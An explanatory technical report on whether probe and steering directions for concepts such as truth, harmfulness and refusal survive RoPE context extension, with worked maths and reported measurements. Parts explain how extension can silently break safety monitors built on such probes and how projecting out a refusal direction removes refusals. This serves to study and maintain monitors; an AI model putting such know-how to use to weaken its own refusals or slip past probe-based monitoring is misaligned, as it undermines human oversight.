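# Whether concept directions survive context-extension fine-tuning of language models

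## Concept directions and how context windows are extended

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model on short ones first and lengthen the window later. Windows have grown very long this way. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 among the widely used models that accept a million tokens.

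Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal vectors, including truth, sentiment, the harmfulness of a request, refusal and the persona a model adopts. Developers can use these directions to monitor a model or change its behaviour. Finding one takes labelled examples and some care, so it matters whether a direction found in the original model still works after the model's context window is extended.

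### Hidden states and the three uses of a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector of n numbers, often a few thousand, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, written h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines h as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer.

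A concept direction is a vector in this space along which a concept varies. The commonest way to find one needs a set of texts that show the concept and a set that do not. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker took true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions; for sentiment they took 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. The model processes every text, the researcher records h at the last token, and the direction is the difference between the two averages:

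v = (1/N) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(x⁻)

Here x⁺ runs over the N positive examples and x⁻ over the M negative ones. This is the difference in means, and it can be computed from few examples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes steering with vectors from 50 synthetic examples on each side. The same subtraction gives a refusal direction when the positive examples are harmful requests and the negative ones are harmless.

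One use of a direction is reading. A probe is a linear classifier with a weight vector w, and its score for a hidden state is the dot product wᵀh. Above some cutoff the probe reports that the concept is present. Another use is steering, which adds the direction to the hidden state while the model generates text:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. One can also project the direction out. With v̂ for v scaled to length one, the operation is

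h → h − (v̂ᵀh) v̂

which deletes whatever component h has along v and leaves every other component alone. Projection is a good test of whether a model depends on a direction. If refusals disappear once the refusal direction has gone, the direction was more than a correlate of refusing.

The vector that detects a concept best may not be the one that steers the model best. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best separator of two classes is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance of hidden states within each class. This formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of vectors between this separator and the difference in means, in three models from different families. Vectors nearer the difference in means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer,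 model and concept. Context extension could therefore make a probe less accurate without weakening the steering vector, if long-context training changed how widely examples vary within each class but not the class means.

### How rotary position encoding works

Attention needs to know the order of the tokens. In each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block, the model computes a query vector and a key vector from every hidden state, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. Nothing in that dot product depends on position. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, puts position in by rotation. It splits the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs and turns pair i, for a token at position p, through the angle pθ_i, where

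θ_i = b^(−2i/d),  i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The constant b is the base, 10,000 in the original design. Since queries and keys both turn, the attention score depends only on the distance m between the two tokens. It is a sum of waves,

score(m) = Σ A_i cos(mθ_i + φ_i)

in which the content of the query and key fixes the sizes A_i and offsets φ_i. RoPE acts on queries and keys only and never turns the residual stream itself, which is the main reason to expect a concept direction to survive a change of angles.

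Each pair has a wavelength of 2π/θ_i tokens, the distance over which it makes one full turn. In Llama 2, with d = 128 and b = 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns once every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about once every 54,000. The fast (high-frequency) pairs distinguish between a token's near neighbours, and they pass through every angle many times during training. The slow (low-frequency) pairs distinguish between large distances. Llama 2 was trained on 4,096 tokens at a time, so its slowest pair covered only about 8% of a circle. *CoPE* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a training window of 8,192 tokens, the first 35 pairs complete a turn within the window and the other 29 do not.

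Text longer than the window takes those slow pairs to angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions become much worse. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. The original LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.2 within its 2,048-token window and above 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Training on longer text without changing the angles extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 batches. In rotary rescaling, developers therefore first change the angles so that long texts fall within or close to the familiar range, and then train the model.

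### Five ways to rescale the angles

Let s be the new window length divided by the old one. Position interpolation, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides every position index by s, which is equivalent to dividing every θ_i by s. This keeps every pair within its trained range, but the fast pairs then separate neighbouring tokens less. In the fastest pair, the angle between neighbouring tokens falls from 1 radian to 1/s radians. With 1,000 steps of further training, LLaMA 7B reached 32,768 tokens, and its perplexity on 2,048-token passages from books rose only from 7.20 to 7.23. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit lower, at about s = 8, beyond which outputs began to degrade even after fine-tuning.

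By contrast, raising the base b leaves the fastest pair unchanged, because θ_0 = 1 for any base, and slows each later pair more than the one before. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, raised the base of Llama 2 from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows the last pair about 47-fold. In their comparison on the 7B model, after 80 billion tokens of training, the raised-base variant was the only one that could still retrieve the first sentence of a 32,768-token input. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each window length and reports that a model with too small a base can keep a low perplexity on long text while losing the ability to retrieve information from it.

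NTK-aware scaling also raises the base, but by a formula:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

The exponent slows the slowest pair by a factor of exactly s, as position interpolation does, and leaves the fastest pair's speed unchanged. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory from which the method's inventor took the idea that networks need high-frequency inputs to learn fine detail.) The method's weakness is that some fairly slow pairs slow down by less than s, so they still go slightly outside their trained range. Peng and colleagues report that it therefore does worse than position interpolation after fine-tuning, though it does better on models without further training.

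YaRN, which Peng and colleagues built on these attempts, treats each pair according to the number of turns r it makes within the original window. For Llama models, pairs with r above 32 keep their frequency, pairs with r below 1 slow down by the full factor s, and a linear ramp covers those in between:

θ_i′ = (1 − γ) θ_i/s + γθ_i,  where γ rises from 0 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 32

In Llama 2, YaRN leaves 21 of the 64 pairs unchanged and slows 18 by the full factor. It also divides all attention scores by a temperature t, where √(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1. At s = 16, this multiplies every score by about 1.6, on short inputs as well as long ones, so attention becomes more concentrated even where the position angles have hardly changed.

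LongRoPE searches for a separate rescaling factor for each frequency instead of using a closed formula, and keeps the candidates that give the lowest perplexity. The factors must increase from the fast pairs to the slow ones. *DCIS* (2024), which proposes a quicker search, counts 2,560 candidate evaluations for Llama 2 7B under LongRoPE's default settings. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) reports that LongRoPE reaches a window of 2 million tokens after training at 256,000. Its successor, LongRoPE2, is based on the observation that slow pairs are trained less than their wavelengths suggest, because few training texts contain real long-distance dependencies. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), LongRoPE2 searches for both the factors and the border between well-trained and poorly trained pairs. It also trains the model on short samples with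 the original angles and on long samples with the rescaled ones. The extended model therefore keeps its original position encoding for short text, which researchers usually use to estimate concept directions.

For Llama 2 and a sixteenfold extension, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, the formulas slow three sample pairs by these factors:

| Method | Fastest pair (one turn in 6 tokens) | Middle pair (628 tokens) | Slowest pair (about 54,000 tokens) |
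|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Larger base (500,000) | 1 | 7.1 | 47 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 1 | 4.1 | 16 |
| YaRN | 1 | 4.4 | 16 |
| LongRoPE | smallest factor found | in between | largest factor found |

Position interpolation differs from the other methods in the first column, and this difference hurts its performance on short text. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold, using 400 training steps for each method, and then ran HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage. The original model scored 77.8, compared with 77.2 for YaRN, 73.9 for the NTK-aware method and 70.2 for position interpolation.

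### The long-context training that follows

After the angles are changed, long-context training updates the weights, and the amount of training varies widely. Peng and colleagues trained their YaRN models for 400 steps, on fewer than 2 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial and open models whose long-context training ranged from fewer than 20 billion tokens (Nemotron Nano 2) to 840 billion (DeepSeek V3.1).

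Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. They first trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data covering mathematics, code and question answering, all with a context window of 8,192 tokens. Extending the window to 65,536 tokens then took another 50 billion tokens of training for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. Of those tokens, 34% came from long material, chiefly scientific PDFs, some with synthetic exercises inserted, such as counting how often a word occurs. The other 66% was short text from the midtraining mix. In an early trial with 10 billion tokens, scores on a set of short-text benchmarks fell by 2.5 points with the reverse proportions and by 0.8 with the mix the team chose.

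Only the full-attention layers of Olmo 3, one in four, received new angles. The other layers encode position exactly as they did before. They use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend to tokens at most 4,096 positions back, so they never process distances beyond the original window. Ettinger and colleagues tried base scaling, position interpolation and YaRN, each on all layers and on the full-attention layers alone, and got the best results from YaRN on the full-attention layers alone. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* notes that other designs leave RoPE out of selected layers altogether.

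Even so, the stage weakened some short-text abilities. The 7B model's composite score for mathematics fell from 59.8 to 54.4, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 66.9. Scores changed more in AMD's Instella-MoE, which Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, extended from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. They raised the base from 10,000 to 8 million, added YaRN and trained on about 194 billion tokens, at the same peak learning rate as in midtraining. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8, then rose to 81.5 after training on another 20 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics and code. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, describe a more cautious extension of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family. It went from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps, each on 50 to 63 billion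 tokens, with the base rising from 500,000 to 4 million by the end. They held the learning rate at the low value where the previous stage had finished, expressly to limit changes to the model. Two extended models can thus share a rescaling method and a window length but differ greatly in how much they have changed from their originals.

The timing of the extension also matters, especially for refusal. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE underwent extension before post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. GLM 4.5 underwent it after a first round of such training. Two checkpoints from the Olmo 3 or Instella-MoE extension stage may therefore both have only a rudimentary form of refusal to compare.

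### What can happen to a direction, and how to measure it

Suppose a researcher uses the same labelled examples and the same layer to estimate a direction v on the original model and a direction v′ on the extended model. Three outcomes are possible.

- The direction is unchanged: v and v′ agree up to sampling noise, and v works in the extended model as well as v′ does.
- The direction has turned: v and v′ differ by more than noise, but the change is regular enough to undo without new labels. The tool for this is a realignment map, a linear map fitted on the hidden states that the two models produce for the same neutral text. It carries v to a direction that works in the extended model.
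- The direction needs fresh estimation: neither v nor its mapped version works, and only v′, computed from labelled examples on the extended model, does.

If v′ also fails, the concept no longer lies along a single direction at that layer, and researchers have to try another layer or another kind of classifier.

The cosine between v and v′ measures how far the direction has turned. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a measured cosine should be compared with both. According to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the cosine of two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 to 0.020 for hidden states of 2,560 to 4,096 numbers. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, but the angle between the vectors is still more than 70 degrees.

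The ceiling is below 1 because two estimates of the same direction in the same model, made from different examples, never agree perfectly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeds 0.9 with 100 samples and 0.95 with 150. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, their cosine with each other is only about 0.95², or 0.90. So a researcher who used separate sets of 150 examples for the two models could measure a cosine of about 0.90 even if the direction hadn't changed. Using the same examples in both models removes much of that noise.

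Cosine similarity doesn't directly measure performance, so the next measure is the AUROC of a carried-over probe, which is trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the extended one. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing this AUROC with that of a new probe trained on the extended model shows how much performance is lost by reusing the original probe. Comparing both with the AUROC of a realigned probe shows whether the direction has turned or needs to be estimated again.

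A deployed monitor also has a cutoff, which does not affect AUROC. If extension adds the same vector c to every hidden state, both class means shift by c, so the difference in means stays the same, the cosine is exactly 1 and the AUROC does not change. But every probe score moves by wᵀc, so a monitor with its old cutoff may flag half of all harmless prompts, or nothing at all. This shift shows up in the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, which is the share of negative examples that the probe flags with the cutoff set on the original model. If only this rate changes, the direction is unchanged and the monitor needs a new cutoff.

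Steering needs its own measure, the steering effect, which is the change in behaviour from adding the direction, for example in the likelihood of true answers. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any vector will change a model's output, so a fair comparison holds the side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker measure how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then compare the directions' steering effects at the same small shift. The same procedure would work for v and v′ in an extended model.

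No study found so far applies these measures to truth, refusal, harmfulness, sentiment and persona directions together in two models that differ only in context extension. However, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both have public checkpoints from before and after the extension stage.

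## What theory predicts for a direction when rotary angles are rescaled

RoPE acts on only one part of the network, which limits what rotary rescaling can do to a concept direction before any further training. For the current token i, an attention head converts its attention scores into weights A_ij, one for each token j up to i, which are positive and add up to 1. Separately, it computes a value vector W_V x_j from each token's hidden state x_j, and an output matrix W_O carries the result back into the residual stream. The head adds this vector to token i:

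o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that which tokens a head reads from, set by the attention weights A_ij, is completely separable from what it reads and writes, set by the matrices W_V and W_O. RoPE enters only the attention weights. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) describes the value pathway as position-blind, meaning that two tokens with equal attention weight contribute in the same way at any distance.

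Right after a developer changes the angles, the token embeddings, value matrices, output matrices and feed-forward weights are unchanged. In the first layer, the vectors W_O W_V x_j are also unchanged, and only the attention weights used to mix them differ. From the second layer on, the hidden states x_j differ too, because they contain the first layer's altered mixtures. Each head's output still lies in the same small subspace, but it may be a different vector within it.

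A concept direction can turn even if every head still writes along the same directions, because it is usually a sum of contributions from several heads. Suppose one head copies evidence of harmfulness to the last token along one vector, and another head copies other evidence along a perpendicular vector. If each gives the relevant words 60% of its attention, the concept direction is proportional to (0.6, 0.6). If rescaling cuts the first head's share to 30%, the direction becomes proportional to (0.3, 0.6), a turn of about 18 degrees. Halving both shares would shorten the vector without turning it.

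Some newer designs are an exception. According to García-Castellanos and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 uses a compressed vector as both key and value, so positional information leaks into the values, and the model has to apply an inverse rotation to the output. Together, the two rotations multiply W_V by a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, so new angles change what a head writes as well as which tokens it attends to.

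### How far the angles move

*LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens after raising its rotary base b from 500,000 to 20 million. The model's heads have 128 dimensions, rotated in pairs, and pair i turns b^(−i/64) radians per token, so pair 32 turns 1/√b. Over 1,000 tokens, pair 32 turns 1.41 radians with the old base and 0.22 with the new one, while pair 0 turns 1,000 radians with either. Position interpolation would divide every angle by 4 for the same extension.

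| Pair | Radians over 1,000 tokens, base 500,000 | Base 20 million | Position interpolation by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 16 | 37.6 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| 32 | 1.41 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 48 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 63 | 0.0025 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

The larger base slows the last pair the most, by a factor of 38, but this hardly matters on short text because the cosine of either angle is nearly 1. The pairs that matter at a given distance are those that turn through a sizeable part of a circle over it, as pair 32 does over 1,000 tokens. If a query and key match in that pair, its contribution to the attention score rises from 16% of its maximum (the cosine of 1.41) to 98% (the cosine of 0.22). If that maximum is 2, the score rises by 1.6. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the weight of the key's token grows about fivefold relative to a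 token whose score has not changed.

Prompts for estimating a direction are often only tens of tokens long. Over 50 tokens, pair 32 hardly turns with either base, but pair 16 turns 1.88 radians with the old base and 0.75 with the new one. The change therefore affects short prompts too, though it affects fewer pairs than in long prompts.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* proves that, for queries and keys with independent random components, a key similar to the query outscores a random key by an amount proportional to Σ cos(mθ_i), where m is the distance in tokens. At 1,000 tokens, 32 of the 64 pairs turn less than a quarter circle with the original angles, compared with 39 with either the larger base or position interpolation. Rescaling should therefore make matching tokens at that distance stand out more, at least on average.

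Heads that match content are the most exposed to rescaling. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found that Gemma 7B uses its fastest-rotating pairs to build heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. They also found that its queries and keys have much larger norms on average in the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) supports this division with an experiment in which the frequencies available to a model determined which tasks it got right.

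In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN with a scaling factor of s = 2 to Qwen2.5-0.5B, without further training. The average attention pattern of a positional head barely changed, but a content-matching head on a long input shifted much of its attention between tokens around the passage it was supposed to retrieve. They argue that no rescaling formula can avoid this shift, because the slowest rotary pairs must slow down by at least a factor of s to stay within their trained range.

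Position interpolation also disturbs positional heads. When the context is stretched fourfold, the new score at distance m is the old score at distance m/4, so a head whose score was highest for the previous token now peaks four tokens back. The model still works to some extent. Chen and colleagues stretched LLaMA 7B fourfold and measured a perplexity below 20 before any fine-tuning. Using a larger rotary base changes the scores for nearby tokens less. Xiong and colleagues calculate that raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 slows the rotation of pair 1 by only 6%.

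Rescaling the rotary angles can reverse which of two tokens an attention head scores higher. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that when two keys are the same distance from a query, which one scores higher can depend on that distance. In the paper's illustration, the key "France" scores higher than "chair" for the query "country" at distance 0, but lower further away. Position interpolation is equivalent to changing the distance, so it can cause the same reversal even when the tokens haven't moved.

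### Shared shifts, class-dependent changes and rotations

What these altered mixtures do to a concept direction depends on whether they affect positive and negative examples alike. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean hidden states of the two classes in the original model. Any change in the means can be written as

μ₊′ = μ₊ + c + δ,  μ₋′ = μ₋ + c − δ

where c is the shift that both classes share and δ is the part that differs by class. Subtracting gives v′ = v + 2δ.

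Chat prompts all contain the same template tokens, such as the markers around the user's message. If a first-layer head moves some attention from one template token to another in every prompt, it adds nearly the same vector to the last token of every prompt, which contributes to c. If a head moves attention away from the words that make a request harmful, the last token loses different information in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, which contributes to δ.

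A shared shift harms only the frozen threshold, and the damage depends on the size of wᵀc relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 5% of them. A shift of one standard deviation towards the harmful side raises the false-positive rate to 26%, and a shift of two raises it to 64%. A shift of one standard deviation the other way lowers it to 0.4%, but the monitor then misses more harmful prompts.

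A class-dependent change can damage the ranking itself. If scores in both classes are normal with standard deviation σ, and their means are g apart, then

AUROC = Φ(g / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The change turns g into g + 2wᵀδ. If g falls from 3σ to 1.5σ, the AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.86. At g = 0 it is 0.5, and below that the probe ranks examples backwards.

However, the part of δ perpendicular to w does not affect g. For example, if v = (2, 0), v′ = (2, 2) and the probe reads only the first coordinate, the direction turns by 45 degrees but the old probe separates the classes as well as before. A new probe might do better still, but someone looking only at the low cosine would wrongly conclude that the old one had failed.

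The remaining case is a rotation R of the whole space, so that h′ = Rh for every text. This also produces a c and a δ, but both follow from the same R. The difference in means becomes Rv, and the old probe gets worse the further R turns its weight vector. Because (Rw)ᵀ(Rh) = wᵀh, a probe realigned to weights Rw gives every text the same score as before, and the old threshold works again.

| Change in hidden states | Difference in means | AUROC of the frozen probe | Frozen threshold | Repair |
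|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift c in both classes | Still v | No change | Off by wᵀc | New threshold |
| Shifts of +δ and −δ | v + 2δ | Rises or falls with wᵀδ | Harmless scores move by −wᵀδ | Usually new labels |
| Rotation R of the whole space | Rv | Falls as R turns w | Unreliable | Realignment map from neutral text |

### Two cases in which similar hidden states mislead

Researchers often summarize how much a model has changed by the cosine between the hidden states that the original and extended models produce for the same token. Dong and colleagues average this cosine over all positions in a text and report 0.91 to 0.95 for three extended Llama-3-8B models after long-context training. Two toy cases show why a high average is weak evidence about whether a concept direction has survived.

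In one example, the class means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and context extension adds (0, 3) to both, giving (10, 4) and (10, 2). The cosine between the old and new means is about 0.96 in each class. The difference in means is (0, 2) before and after, so the concept direction is unchanged. But a probe that thresholds the second coordinate at 0 now labels both class means as positive.

In the other example, the space has three dimensions, and the class means (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) move to (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The cosine between each mean's old and new positions is higher, at 0.99. But the difference in means rotates 90 degrees, from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 2), so the old probe performs at chance.

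The problem comes from the large first coordinate, which dominates the cosine even though both classes share it and it carries no information about the concept. If hidden states keep their lengths, guaranteeing that v turns by less than 30 degrees would require a cosine of about 0.999 for classes this close together. Researchers therefore cannot use raw hidden-state similarity alone to determine whether a direction is unchanged, needs a new threshold or has been lost. Subtracting each model's own average hidden state first makes the cosine more useful. The cosine between old and new class means is then 1 in the case with the shared shift and 0 in the case with the turned direction.

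### What further training can and cannot hold in place

Long-context training adapts the weights to the new angles and can undo some of the disturbance without changing the value pathway. If a head attends to a fixed distance r, pair i is now off by the constant angle r(θ_i − θ_i′), and rotating the query weights for that pair by the same amount restores the old score. A head that matches content at many distances can't be repaired this way, because its error grows with distance and a constant correction cancels it at only one distance. Such a head will probably end up with a somewhat different attention pattern, and the later layers will adapt to the mixture it outputs.

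The training objective rewards correct next-token predictions and has no term for concept directions. Many different sets of hidden states lead to the same predictions. As an extreme example, Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream and all the matrices that interact with it does not change the model's behaviour. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary long-context training only partly restored the original hidden states, so they added a loss term that rewards similarity to the original model's hidden states on short text. They applied it only to selected layers because matching every layer might significantly weaken the model on long text.

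Longer training gives a direction more chances to move. Xiong and colleagues trained their 7B model for 100,000 steps, a hundred times as many as Chen and colleagues, with the same peak learning rate, but a concept direction did not necessarily move further as a result.

A rotation of the whole space is still unlikely. The embeddings and the input and output matrices of every block would have to rotate together, and because this joint rotation leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along it. The extended model also starts with the original model's weights, and so with the same coordinates. In contrast, two models trained from different random starting points have no coordinates in common, so a direction from one means nothing in the other without a realignment map.

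The gradient argument does not rule out some slow turning of the space, because practical optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight and random batches add noise. Parts of the space can also turn while the rest stays fixed. Still, context extension seems more likely to produce shared shifts and class-dependent changes than turning.

### A simulation of drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reach a much more alarming conclusion about frozen probes. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and recorded last-token hidden states from two Qwen models, a 0.6B base model and a 4B instruction-tuned model. They scaled each vector to length 1 and trained a logistic-regression probe, which had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then altered the test vectors artificially, in increasing amounts σ, and applied the frozen probe to them,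 without updating either model.

With σ below 0.01, the AUROC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, which is chance. The probe's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift of σ = 0.02 as about one degree and conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

The one-degree figure is wrong for the paper's main form of drift, which adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates and σ = 0.02, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Adding it to a hidden state of length 1 turns the vector by about 31 degrees. It isn't surprising that a probe fails after a change this large, but the change is not a minimal update.

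Another form of drift adds σ times a fixed unit vector to every hidden state, then restores the length to 1. This shifts all the states almost equally, so it should barely change the AUROC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all their forms of drift, including this one, lowered the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitudes. Their printed formula can't easily explain that drop, so the code may differ from the formula, or another step in the pipeline may be responsible. Their theoretical estimate doesn't predict a collapse either. At σ = 0.02, it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, at which normally distributed noise would flip only about 5% of typical decisions.

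Their warning about confidence is sounder, and it doesn't depend on the simulation. In the toy case with the shared shift, let the second coordinate be the score of a logistic probe. A typical negative example goes from a score of −1, which the probe classifies correctly with 73% confidence, to a score of 2, which it classifies wrongly with 88% confidence. A developer who watched only average confidence would think the probe had improved.

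Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause other kinds of drift. Independent noise is a particularly poor model of context extension, because the extended model applies the same new weights and angles to every prompt. Similar prompts should therefore move in similar ways, and a realignment map or a new probe can use that regularity, which independent noise lacks. A simulation with a preset drift size also cannot show how large c and δ are in a real pair of models.

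## Measured changes in hidden states and attention heads after extension

Dong and colleagues measured how far context extension shifts a model's hidden states. They used 1,000 passages from SlimPajama, a corpus of mostly web text. Each passage was 8,192 tokens long, the original context window of Llama-3-8B, so the original and extended models processed the same text at a length both can handle.

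Two of the extended models were made by raising Llama-3-8B's rotary base and then training on 1 billion tokens, in sequences of about 32,000 tokens for one model and 128,000 for the other. The third was an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B that Gradient AI had extended to 262,000 tokens. Each model was measured right after the change of base, with the original weights still in place, and again after long-context training. One measure was the average cosine similarity between the original and extended models' hidden states. The other was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights of the same head in the two models, which is 0 if the head distributes its attention identically in both.

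| Extended model | Rotary base | Cosine, new angles only | Cosine, after training | Attention divergence (×10⁻⁵), new angles only | Attention divergence (×10⁻⁵), after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32K | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128K | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 262K | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

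A larger base moves the hidden states further from the original model's, and long-context training partly reverses this shift. Training removed 57% to 75% of the attention divergence and closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between the cosine and 1. After training, the three models also differ less in how far they are from their originals.

The absolute attention figures are hard to believe. By a standard bound (Pinsker's inequality), a divergence of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ means that, on average, at most 0.4% of a head's attention moves between tokens, which seems too little to turn the hidden states by more than 20 degrees. The printed formula sums over the 8,192 key positions, but the code may have averaged over them. If so, the true divergence would be about 0.3, but the comparison between rows would still hold.

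### What the average cosine leaves open

If hidden states keep their length, a cosine of 0.95 means that the average change is about 32% as long as the hidden state, and a cosine of 0.91 means that it is about 42% as long. If a concept's difference in means is a tenth as long as a typical hidden state, the change is three or four times as long as the concept vector. The cosine does not show how much of this change is common to harmful and harmless prompts, so the concept direction could be intact or perpendicular to its old position, as in the toy cases on cosine.

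The average also covers all positions in a long passage, whereas researchers usually estimate a direction at the last token of a short prompt and at a single layer. New rotary angles matter less over short distances, so hidden states for short prompts may have changed less than these figures suggest. The choice of layer probably matters too. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 4 Scout an input that repeated one 2,048-token block 64 times and compared hidden states at the same point in each copy. The states differed more with every layer. The experiment measured the effect of position within one model, not of extension, but it shows how small differences in attention can grow through the layers.

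Dong and colleagues found that models with a higher cosine tended to keep more of their general ability after extension. They compared 15 extended models with their originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model with the highest cosine, 0.946, kept 96.1% of its original score, and the one with the lowest, 0.856, kept 87.2%. Across all 15 models, the correlation between cosine and retained score works out to about 0.95.

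Twelve of these were their own extensions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on 256 million tokens per stage, so some comparisons isolate the size of the rotary change. At a window of 32K, raising the base to 5 million gave a cosine of 0.943, and an extreme base of 5 × 10²⁰ gave 0.856. Position interpolation gave 0.917 when it divided positions by 4 and 0.862 when it divided them by 16. Drift also accumulated over successive extensions. As one model went from 8K to 128K in four doublings, its cosine fell to 0.946, 0.927, 0.912 and then 0.901.

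The correlation does not establish that drift in hidden states causes the loss of ability, since a harsher change of angles could cause both. It is also too loose to predict the result for a single model, as two models with cosines of 0.900 and 0.901 kept 91.1% and 88.3% of their MMLU scores. Still, a large drop on short-text benchmarks is an easily obtained sign that the hidden states have moved a lot. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that they have not moved, because a model can answer MMLU questions just as well with its refusal direction in a different place.

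### Fast repair, then slow decline

Dong and colleagues saved checkpoints while training Llama-3-8B with a 32K-token context window and tested them on four short-text benchmarks. Scores recovered within about 32 steps (about 66 million tokens), then gradually fell as training continued. They attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data.

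Olmo 3 7B's extension stage uses 50 billion tokens, about 750 times as many as those 32 steps, so by this measure nearly all of a commercial extension takes place after the repair. The decline does not necessarily continue for that long. Dong and colleagues note that models trained on more than 100 billion tokens have kept or even improved some short-text abilities. They also tracked benchmark scores rather than cosines from checkpoint to checkpoint, so hidden states may not have changed in the same way.

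Some of the damage seems avoidable. When Dong and colleagues trained only the attention blocks and left the feed-forward weights unchanged, the model averaged 39.2 on two coding benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for the original model and 29.3 after training all weights. Attention-only training also scored higher than training all weights (85.9 against 82.8) on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks such as finding a hidden fact. These results are for this model after 1 billion tokens of training.

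In *How Training Window Length Shapes Neural Language Model Weights*, Bugaud trained small models from scratch at ten window lengths, from 128 to 65,536 tokens, training each on 500 million tokens. The largest was a transformer with 81 million parameters. Weights from a model trained with a short window failed badly at a longer one, but 100 steps of fine-tuning closed the gap.

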